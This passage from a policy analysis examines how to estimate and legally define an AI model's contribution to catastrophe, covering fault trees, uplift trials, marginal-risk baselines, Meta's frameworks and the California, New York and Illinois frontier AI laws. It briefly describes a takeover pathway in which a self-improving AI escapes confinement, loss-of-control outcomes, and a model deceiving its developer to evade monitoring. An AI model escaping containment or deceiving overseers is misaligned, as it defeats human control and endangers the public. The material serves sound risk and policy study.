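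Bengio accepts that a system that could do harm may never do any, but he argues that nobody yet knows how to align such a system's goals with human values well enough, and that its greater power may amplify a slight mismatch. He also accepts that people may never build such a system, even once they know how. But someone might build one to kill people, or a company or an army might build one by accident while trying to make its AI more capable and autonomous.

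"Could" therefore covers two uncertainties. If there is a 20% chance that someone builds such a system and a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, the overall chance is 2%. If the second figure is instead one in a million, the overall chance is one in five million, but the system still counts as potentially rogue. The definition is therefore useful for deciding which systems to study, but not for ranking them by risk.

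What a model "could" do also depends on which changes to it one considers possible. If a chatbot is safe only because it refuses to discuss viruses, publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) lets anyone with some skill retrain it to stop refusing. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, testers assume that attackers will try to trick a closed model into answering, and that attackers who can download a model's weights may also retrain it. So the same model could contribute to more catastrophes if Meta published its weights than if it kept them private.

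### Estimating a contribution with fault trees and pathways

To estimate how likely a possible catastrophe is, analysts usually break the route to it into steps. One tool for this is the fault tree, which engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The outcome goes at the top, and the events and conditions that could combine to produce it go underneath. An AND gate means everything below it has to happen, and an OR gate means any one of the things below it is enough.

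Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for catastrophes in which a superintelligent AI takes control from humanity. It begins with a "seed AI", which can improve itself again and again. Six conditions all have to hold:

1. Self-improvement of this kind can produce a superintelligence.
2. Humans create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
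4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The third condition has its own branch because containment has two layers. One layer limits the AI's self-improvement, and the other confines any superintelligence that results. Confinement fails if the developers don't use any or if the AI escapes. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developers use no confinement, and a 50% chance that the AI escapes if they do use it. The probability that confinement fails is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Suppose also that the limits on self-improvement have a 50% chance of failing, independently of confinement.

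The result depends heavily on how one joins the two layers. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either layer fails, which is an OR gate and gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%. They then restate this as an AI taking off *and* nothing containing it, which is an AND gate and gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The AND gate fits their story better, since an AI that never became superintelligent would not be an uncontained superintelligence. If each of the other five conditions has a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.9% with the AND gate and 2.5% with the OR gate. Elsewhere in the tree, where they are unsure which gate is right, Barrett and Baum label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest assigning a probability to each possibility.

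The same tree also gives an estimate of what a single project contributes. Suppose that without a company's research, the chance of anyone creating a seed AI would be 40% instead of 50%. With the AND gate, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.75% instead of 0.94%, so the research contributes about 0.19 percentage points. If other people halved the chance that containment fails, the company's contribution would also halve, even though its research had not changed.

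Chin's biological pathway is a single chain of events. A developer builds and releases a biological design tool, an AI program that helps design biological agents or their parts. An attacker uses it to help design an agent, then produces and releases the agent, and many people die. Chin assigns no probabilities to these steps, but suppose an attacker without the tool has a 20% chance of getting the design right, then a 10% chance of producing the agent, then a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1%. If the tool doubles the chance of a good design to 40%, the overall chance rises to 2%.

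If the attacker has only a 1% chance of managing production, the same tool raises the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. It helps with design as much as before, but it adds a tenth as much to the overall chance because the attacker usually fails at production. If the chance of managing production is 10% again and the attacker also has a chatbot that doubles it, the design tool and the chatbot would each add one percentage point alone, but together they raise the overall chance from 1% to 4%. Chin reports that researchers disagree about how much chatbots alone help with biological weapons, and that combining chatbots with biological tools presents clearer risks.

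These methods only cover routes that somebody has thought of. Chin notes that arguments about a sudden AI takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps, and illustrates such a takeover with a fictional story in which an AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard missing scenarios as the main weakness of current risk analysis. A standard insurance model adds up the losses from each event, so the expected loss is the frequency of events multiplied by the average loss per event. If nobody has imagined a kind of event, its frequency in the model is zero.

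Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team should write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters should independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. There is a precedent in terrorism insurance, where a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner and the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to temper excessive pessimism as well, because an implausible catastrophe is harder to take seriously once it is written out in detail. They admit that it can't remove all the uncertainty. A fault tree with accurate numbers but missing branches will still underestimate the risk.

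### Measuring one step in the laboratory

Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to AI, withhold it from another and compare how well they do. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to how well they did. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that the exercise doesn't show whether the same teams would later have arrived at a deadlier weapon or found other ways to use the model.

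Planning an attack is easier than carrying out the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues studied laboratory work in a randomized trial, reported in February 2026, of 153 novices, some of whom had access to AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) reached the main endpoint, the outcome chosen in advance for judging the trial, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). One person's result could have erased the difference.

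A later analysis of individual tasks was more favourable to AI. It estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, which is a reason to trust it less.

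This uncertainty grows with each task an attack requires. If an attack needed three such tasks in a row and AI had the same effect on each, the estimate of 1.4 would become 1.4³, or about 2.7, and the interval would run from about 0.4 to 18. (Real tasks are not this uniform, and no probability can exceed 100%.) The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence about whether they would have made a rare success somewhat more common, the question that matters most when the outcome is a catastrophe.

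The trial also can't show how much newer models would help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score around 52% on a virology test, compared with around 22% for experts. But it describes the evidence that AI helps with biological attacks as "more ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". It rates trials with experts, which Anthropic has run, as the most relevant evidence on the risk, but notes that companies have not standardized them. A high test score shows that a model knows more than the person asking, but that person may still fail at the laboratory work.

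### Compared with what?

Every uplift study has a control group, and someone has to decide what that group may use. The same decision comes up whenever anyone estimates an AI system's contribution. The marginal risk of a system is p1 − p0, where p1 is the probability of catastrophe with the system and p0 is the probability at the baseline. Suppose a catastrophe has an annual probability of 0.5% once a certain model is available. Its marginal risk depends on what one assumes attackers would otherwise have had:

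| Baseline | p0 | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind, not even in search engines | 0.05% | 0.45 points |
| Search engines and textbooks | 0.1% | 0.4 points |
| Other released models that are just as capable | 0.5% | 0 |

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists further baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI (for example, by allowing only the technology of 2023), from post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. Many company policies don't make clear which kind they use.

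Williams and colleagues point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. But this is mostly true when marginal risk is expressed as a ratio. An experiment might show that a model makes attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If the annual risk without the model is 0.1%, that adds 0.04 percentage points, and if it is 1%, that adds 0.4. Calculating the added risk still requires an estimate of the absolute risk.

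Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make the best-known case for marginal comparison. They write about general-purpose models whose weights are widely available. They find that existing research on misuse is not good enough to say how much risk these models add to what people could already do with older technology. They also think that much of the disagreement arises because researchers have studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. Applied to a virus grown by a small group of terrorists, the steps would be:

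1. Specify the threat, including who the terrorists are and what they want to do.
2. Estimate the existing risk, for example from what they could learn from the internet.
3. Look at existing defences, such as companies that check orders for dangerous DNA.
4. Gather evidence on how much risk the open model adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

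Without the second step, almost any source of information could look dangerous. A chatbot that explains how viruses spread gives a terrorist useful information, but so does a school biology textbook. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning and adds that most evaluations still don't compare models with such baselines systematically. But it warns that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because anyone can modify an open-weight model afterwards. The risk from a model like DeepSeek-R1 grows if people can bypass its safeguards and use its better reasoning for harm.

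Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers treat it as a reason to give more weight to marginal comparison. They compared their open-weight model with open and closed models that people could already use, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against relying on such comparisons alone, because a company can quickly withdraw a closed model but not an open one.

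The second argument seems right when the existing model is closed. Suppose a closed model has already raised the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, and another company releases the weights of an equally capable model. The marginal risk is zero this year. But if the first company fixes its model next year, the open model keeps the risk at 0.5% when it would otherwise have returned to 0.1%, so the open release adds 0.4 percentage points a year from then on. The problem doesn't arise if an equally capable open model is already available, because nobody can withdraw that one either.

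### Five models that each add nothing

Now suppose five companies have each released an equally capable model. The annual risk of a catastrophe would be 0.1% without any of these models, and it is 0.5% with one or more of them, because an attacker needs only one. If any one company withdrew its model, the risk would stay at 0.5%, so each model's marginal risk is zero. Yet the five together add 0.4 percentage points. This is the problem of overdetermination again, with probabilities.

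One could also divide the 0.4 points by adding the models in order of release, which assigns all 0.4 to the first model and nothing to the rest. Or one could average each model's share over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value. Five models can come in 120 orders, and each model is first in 24 of them, so each gets 24/120 × 0.4 = 0.08 points.

| Method | First model | Each of the other four | Total |
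|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one model and keep the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of release | 0.4 points | 0 | 0.4 points |
| Shapley value | 0.08 points | 0.08 points | 0.4 points |

Which figure to use depends on the decision. If one company is deciding whether to withdraw its model and the other four won't follow, the correct estimate of the effect is zero. If a government can make all five companies add a safeguard, the relevant figure is 0.4 points. Counting by order of release would give every company a reason to wait for another to go first. The Shapley value avoids that, but like the degree of responsibility, it shrinks as more companies release equivalent models. With 20 such models, it is 0.02 points each.

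The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that even a single company's share of the risk is too big to dismiss. There are only three to ten leading developers, so the marginal risk from one of them should naively be a tenth to a third of the total. This is roughly the Shapley calculation, and it doesn't show that withdrawing one model would make a difference. But if the total risk is far too high, a tenth of it may be too high as well. The post also objects that marginal reasoning is anti-cooperative, because developers should be agreeing not to build dangerous systems at all. None of the five companies can reduce the risk alone, for example, but an agreement between them could remove all 0.4 points.

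An extra model may add some risk even if it does no better than the others on capability tests. Williams and colleagues give two reasons. Some risks grow with the number of people who use unsafe models, and a new model may bring new users. Two models with slightly different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, as with the design tool and the chatbot.

A company may also be wrong about its competitors. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. To judge marginal risk properly, a company has to know what the other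 model can do and how well its safeguards work. It may overestimate the other model's abilities from public claims, or miss safeguards that the competitor keeps secret. Either mistake would make its own safeguards look less necessary than they are.

### How small increases add up

A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a steady increase in risk. Suppose a regulator allows any new model whose risk is no more than 25% above that of the model before it. Five models come out, each 20% riskier than the last, starting from an annual risk of 0.1%. The regulator would allow all five, although the fifth is about twice as risky as the first.

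| Release | Annual risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.144% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.173% | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.207% | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 0.249% | 20% | 149% |

All five models pass, and the risk ends at 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times its starting level. After ten releases it would be more than six times as high as at the start. If the regulator had compared every model with the starting point, the second would have failed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns of this kind of exponential growth, which others call the "boiling frog" problem.

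Other industries use moving baselines without letting the accepted risk drift upwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose French name means "globally at least as good". Under GAMAB, a new system may not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. The allowed increase is therefore 0% rather than 25%, so the baseline can't rise. The state of the art is also a demanding standard, whereas the most dangerous model on the market is the weakest standard an AI company could compare itself with. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

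A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed standards are consistent and clear, but that they could hold a developer back if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative about individual releases over time, because a new model may score very high against the technology of 2023 but change nothing if similar models have been freely available for years.

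Both figures are therefore worth calculating. A pre-AI baseline is the right one for identifying dangerous AI systems, because against a post-AI baseline a dangerous system stops counting as soon as another company copies it. But estimating what one more release will change requires a post-AI baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

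### Meta's two frameworks

Meta has tried to base a safety policy on contribution to catastrophe. Meta (2025) begins with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a biological weapon that kills many people. Its staff and outside experts then map the causal pathways that could lead to each outcome and write threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of a pathway. They list the abilities a model would need for each scenario and test for them. Meta starts with outcomes because AI abilities change quickly, while the outcomes people want to prevent mostly stay the same.

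Under Meta's framework, an outcome has to meet four criteria. It must be plausible, meaning someone can identify a causal pathway and simulate part of it. It must be catastrophic. It must be "net new", meaning people can't already bring it about with existing tools. And its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harms that build up slowly can therefore fall outside the framework, although Meta says it deals with them in other ways.

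In the 2025 version, a model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta would then stop developing it. A model was "high" risk if it gave significant help without enabling any scenario, and Meta would not release such a model without first reducing the risk. Meta argued that this approach avoided treating a model as dangerous merely because it had a certain ability.

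The word "uniquely" causes problems. Williams and colleagues note that a model met the critical standard only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model", and that it was unclear how Meta would determine this. If Meta owned one of the five equivalent models, its model would not be critical, because attackers could use the other four. Under a literal reading, it would not be high risk either, because that level was for models that did not enable any scenario. Meta would presumably have rated it high risk anyway. But the outcome might no longer have counted as net new, because people could already bring it about with existing tools, including the other companies' models.

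Meta's reasoning about barriers had the same weakness. The 2025 framework said that if a model did not uniquely enable an essential part of a pathway, nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe, because that part would still be a barrier. This is true if the model can't do that part at all, but not if both it and a competitor's model can, because then the part is no longer a barrier.

Meta replaced this document in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It kept the outcomes-first method and the four criteria, but changed most of the tests:

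| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could the model "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Meaning of "net new" | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible with existing tools *without general-purpose AI* |
| Critical risk | Stop development | Develop with safeguards |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with safeguards |
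| Areas covered | Cyber attack, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |

Meta now defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in an outcome. Each of the five equivalent models could be a material factor, so the new test can cover all of them. The change to "net new" also helps, because an outcome still counts when a competitor's model makes it possible. But the consequences are milder. Meta previously had to stop developing a critical model until it found adequate safeguards. It can now continue development if it judges the catastrophic risks acceptable.

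Meta still uses "uniquely" in part of its definition of a critical model. A model is now critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It is also critical if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome. Under that definition, a model that attackers could easily replace with another would probably still be high risk rather than critical when judged on its deployment.

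Meta departs from its usual method for loss of control. It defines the outcomes as failures of control, such as losing the ability to monitor what an AI is doing, because many of the disasters that an uncontrolled AI might cause are hard to foresee. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, so its outcomes leave out the last part of the causal chain. It also tests whether models tend to deceive people or misbehave, which gives some evidence of whether a model that could contribute to a scenario is likely to do so.

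The 2026 framework still mixes its baselines. The "net new" criterion compares a model against a world without general-purpose AI, but Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the control group use existing AI models. If Meta tested the second of the five equivalent models this way, the control group could use the first, and the study would find no uplift. Some of Meta's other tests would still flag the second model because they don't depend on what other models can do. In the cyber tests, for example, a model that solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts goes on to harder ones. So whether Meta treats a copy of an existing dangerous model as dangerous may depend on which test its staff rely on.

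## Causal wording in current law

Exact wording matters more in a statute than in Meta's definition, which the company could change without asking anyone. Three US states now have laws on frontier AI that share almost the same causal definition. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the amended act closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because the developers they cover will operate in those states as well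 as nationwide.

### California's definition, phrase by phrase

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" in one long sentence, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. Broken into parts, it requires:

- a risk that is both foreseeable and material
- and that comes from a frontier developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model
- where that activity "will materially contribute"
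- to more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss
- from a single incident
- in which a frontier model does one of three listed things.

The word "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated. As noted in the discussion of blame, it could also reward developers for not testing, since a developer who runs few tests will foresee few dangers. The statute doesn't specify whose foresight counts. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which would remove most of that reward.

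"Material" appears twice in the statute, with different meanings. A material *risk* is one likely enough to matter, although the statute gives no figure. To *materially contribute* is to play a large enough part in the outcome. A translation model with a hundred million users may well translate a message between two terrorists one day, so the risk is not remote, but its part in their attack would probably be trivial. A model that could design a pathogen but sits on a computer with no network connection could play a large part in an attack, but the risk of that is remote.

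The contribution has to come from something the developer does with the model, which includes "storage". If thieves copy a model's weights from a badly protected server and use them in an attack, the company has not used or deployed the model for that purpose, but its storage of the weights contributed to the attack. "Use" covers a company's own work with a model that it has never released.

The drafters defined "affiliate", "property" and "model weight", but not "materially contribute". "Contribute" can cover a system that the but-for test would miss, as with models A and B. What "materially" requires is less clear. Suppose an attacker solves 200 problems on the way to growing a virus, and a model helps him with one of them. The contribution is tiny if a court looks at the model's share of the work, but it might be decisive if the court asks whether he would have succeeded without the help,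 because he could have been stuck on that problem for a year.

In July 2025, the bill set the floor at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Halving the figure broadened the definition, although most of the other late amendments narrowed the bill. Lost equity value doesn't count towards the $1 billion, so a cyber attack that does $200 million of damage to a company and reduces its market value by $5 billion doesn't reach that threshold.

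The word "contribute" also leaves it unclear which deaths count toward the floor. Suppose a chemical attack would have killed 45 people without a model's help and kills 55 with it. The model's help accounts for only ten deaths, but it arguably contributed to an attack that killed more than 50.

The phrase "single incident" excludes harm that accumulates over separate incidents. Suppose a gang uses an AI agent to attack 60 hospitals over six months, and two patients die in each attack. The July draft would have counted the 120 deaths together because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted text drops the last two terms, so the deaths count together only if a court treats six months of attacks as one incident. The enacted text also seems to exclude slow processes entirely, such as a gradual loss of human control over the economy.

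### What the model has to do

The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

1. giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the act is a cyber attack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
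3. evading the control of its developer or user.

This list mixes the three kinds of definition. Weapons and cyber attacks are domains, and "expert-level" is a capability threshold. The causal phrase only applies to harm that comes through one of these channels, so it excludes any other harm, even if that harm is large and the model clearly contributed to it.

The list leaves out some surprising cases. Suppose that each of the following events kills 200 people and involves a frontier model.

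| Event | Is a risk of it a "catastrophic risk"? |
|---|---|
| An attacker grows and releases a virus with a model's expert-level instructions | Yes |
| An AI agent breaks into a power grid and shuts it down with nobody supervising it | Yes |
| A hacker directs the same agent through the same attack, approving each step | Apparently not |
| An AI system running a chemical plant releases poisonous gas by mistake, while its operators could still switch it off | Probably not |

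The third case is odd because the hacker's supervision takes the attack off the list, even though the victims and the agent's technical work are the same as in the second. The July draft would have covered the attack, because its list included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". For other crimes, the draft also covered conduct with "limited human intervention", while the enacted law covers only conduct with no meaningful human intervention. If a criminal started an agent and checked on it once a day, the agent's crimes would easily fit the draft's wording, but whether they fit the enacted wording depends on whether a daily check is "meaningful".

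The chemical plant case falls outside the definition because its AI system made a mistake. The system didn't help with a weapon, carry out a cyber attack or evade anyone's control, and a human operator who made the same mistake would not have committed murder. So the definition covers harm from malicious or runaway systems, but very little of the harm caused by incompetent ones.

### What the exclusions take out

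California's definition has three exclusions, and each works in a different way.

The exclusion for public information sets a baseline by leaving out risks from model outputs that people can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection links the definition to the governor's working group on frontier AI, which advised policymakers to look at risk beyond that from earlier technologies such as search engines. In the committee's example, a search engine can direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can put that information together and guide the person through making a new one. That guidance isn't available in similar form elsewhere, even though the separate facts may all be public.

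The exclusion doesn't count other foundation models as sources, so a company can't invoke it by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This avoids the problem of the five equivalent models that each seem to add nothing. But if somebody copies the chatbot's answer onto a public website, the information becomes available from a source other than a foundation model, and a literal reading would then exclude it. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply when an agent carries out a cyber attack by itself, even if textbooks describe the technique.

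The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government applies regardless of how much a model contributes to a disaster. A frontier model that picks targets for the US military might contribute as much as a chatbot used by a terrorist, but the risk doesn't count if the activity is lawful. The exclusion doesn't cover foreign governments or US states.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The main definition already requires a material contribution, but from the developer's activities rather than from the model itself. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program uses a frontier model to write reminders, and an ordinary bug in the program deletes everyone's prescriptions. The developer did deploy the model as part of that product, but the exclusion makes clear that the harm doesn't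 count, because the model had no part in the deletion.

### What developers have to report

The same statute uses other causal words for events that have already happened. A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in" death or bodily injury;
- harm follows from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
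- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single injury is enough for the theft and loss-of-control items, whereas catastrophic risk has a minimum severity. The deception item tests for an increased probability of harm and requires no injury, so it can identify a dangerous model before anyone is hurt.

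The item about catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks. If a model contributed to 1,000 deaths in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the item, read literally, would not cover the harm. The developer would have to report it only if it matched one of the other descriptions, even though regulators would most need to hear about an unforeseen kind of disaster.

The July draft counted any theft of a model's weights as an incident. Under the enacted law, a theft counts only once it results in death or injury, which could be long after the theft. The committee's September analysis lists this among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

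### How the law decides who is covered

A threshold of 10^26 operations, rather than any of this wording, determines which models the law applies to. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, and only general-purpose "foundation models" can qualify. A frontier developer is classed as *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The section on civil penalties also applies only to large frontier developers, so it provides no fine for a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that fails to report an incident.

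The causal phrase does not affect which companies and models the law regulates. If the legislature replaced "materially contribute to" with "be the sole cause of", the definition of catastrophic risk would become much narrower, but the law would still cover the same companies and models.

The causal phrase does affect how a regulated company works internally. A large developer has to explain how it sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", and what it does about models that cross them. So the company may sort its own models by something like a causal definition, though the state lets it choose the thresholds.

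The phrase had a larger role in the July draft, which applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. The developer would have had to explain how it excluded any models that posed no material catastrophic risk. The bill would still have selected companies by computing power, but the causal definition would have determined which of their models the safety protocol covered. The legislature later limited the bill to models above the compute threshold.

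The whistleblower protections retain a trace of the older approach, because there the risk determines whether the law applies. They repeat the statute's definition of catastrophic risk but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee of a frontier developer who is responsible for assessing these risks can therefore be protected when warning about a smaller general-purpose model, if the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

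There are good reasons for using numbers elsewhere. The statute requires California's Department of Technology to review the main thresholds every year and to consider whether a developer can know before training a model that the law will apply, how complicated that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does fairly well on all of these, but nobody can measure a model's future contribution to a disaster before training it.

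But legislators knew that these numbers might not match the danger. They included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The committee noted that more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model, and that computing power alone may not remain the best proxy. The Department of Technology can recommend criteria based on capabilities instead. Its annual review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk", so the department doesn't have to check whether the "materially contribute" wording in that definition is working.

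### When the causal words decided more

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given causal wording much more power. An early version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it could "cause or enable" a critical harm. In the committee's later account, the wording is "cause or materially enable". Computing power and cost would still have determined which models were covered, but the causal test would have determined whether developers could release them.

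"Enable" is arguably narrower than "contribute", because to enable something is to make it possible. Suppose an attacker who would have needed three years to grow a virus alone does it in six months with a model's help. The model contributed to the attack, but it is debatable whether it enabled something the attacker could already do. In the case of models A and B, each company could argue that the other's model had already made the attack possible. "Materially" doesn't settle this, because it concerns how much a model helped.

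The 2024 version was broader in other ways. It covered cyber attacks on critical infrastructure whether or not a human directed them, and it counted damage from several related attacks together. Its final catch-all covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which might have included the accident at the chemical plant.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. SB 53 has the same weakness because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, although it imposes much lighter duties on the companies above it.

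New York made a similar change. The first RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines that harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model.

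This version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Unusually, it also covered some models produced by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model was covered if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. So a model could fall under the act because of where its abilities came from, even if its own training was far below the main threshold.

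New York's amending bill repeals the old article and replaces it with one that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including "materially contribute", the list of conduct and the exclusions (New York State Senate, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states use the same definition. The amended act has no ban on deployment and no rule for distilled models. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027.

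### A human between the model and the harm

The first RAISE Act contained the most explicit rule on a question that matters in almost every case of misuse. If a human attacker chooses to use a model's instructions, does the harm still count as the developer's doing? Under that act it counted only if all of these were true:

- the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm;
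- the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a *probable* consequence of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols.

If an attacker learns how to grow a virus from a chatbot, the chatbot's answer is a substantial factor in the attack, and a filter might have stopped it. But the attack may not count as a probable consequence of releasing the chatbot. If the developer had estimated a 1% chance that someone would use the chatbot to kill a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths. Few people would think that acceptable, yet most would not call an event with a 1% chance probable. Read literally, this condition would excuse developers in exactly those cases where a catastrophe is unlikely but enormous. A court could have avoided this result by reading "probable"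 loosely.

The condition about prevention is a test of fault. If two chatbots gave the same instructions and the attacks killed the same number of people, the harm might count against only one developer because only that developer had a reasonable safeguard available. This is sensible for assigning blame but less useful for identifying dangerous systems, because a danger that nobody knows how to prevent would not count.

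The amended act drops the whole rule without replacing it, so anything that remains of it has to come from the wording of the definition. A model that gives expert-level help with a weapon must be helping someone, so the part about weapons would cover almost nothing if a human decision always cancelled the model's contribution. For cyber attacks and other crimes, by contrast, meaningful human supervision excludes the conduct from the definition. New York's drafters had already moved in this direction when they changed "limited human intervention", in an earlier State Senate print, to "no meaningful human intervention" in the version the governor first signed.

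The amended act keeps a clause saying that nothing in its section on violations prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. The clause preserves this argument but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. It may also be of limited use, because the act's penalties are for failures such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident. A company that failed to report an attack can't excuse that failure by blaming the attacker, unless the attacker's role means that there was no reportable incident.

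The harm a model causes can also depend on changes made by someone other than its developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), when the governor signed the first act, she described an agreement to let developers explain the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a modified model. This would help a company if strangers had retrained its open-weight model. The January 2026 amending bill contains no such provision.

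Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses practically the same definition. It has the same floor of 50 people or $1 billion, list of conduct, exclusions, and thresholds for computing power and revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure of 10^26 operations to the federal Executive Order 14110, which used it for reporting requirements. The Illinois act has no special rule for intervening humans and no counterpart to New York's clause about blaming someone else. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028.

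### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

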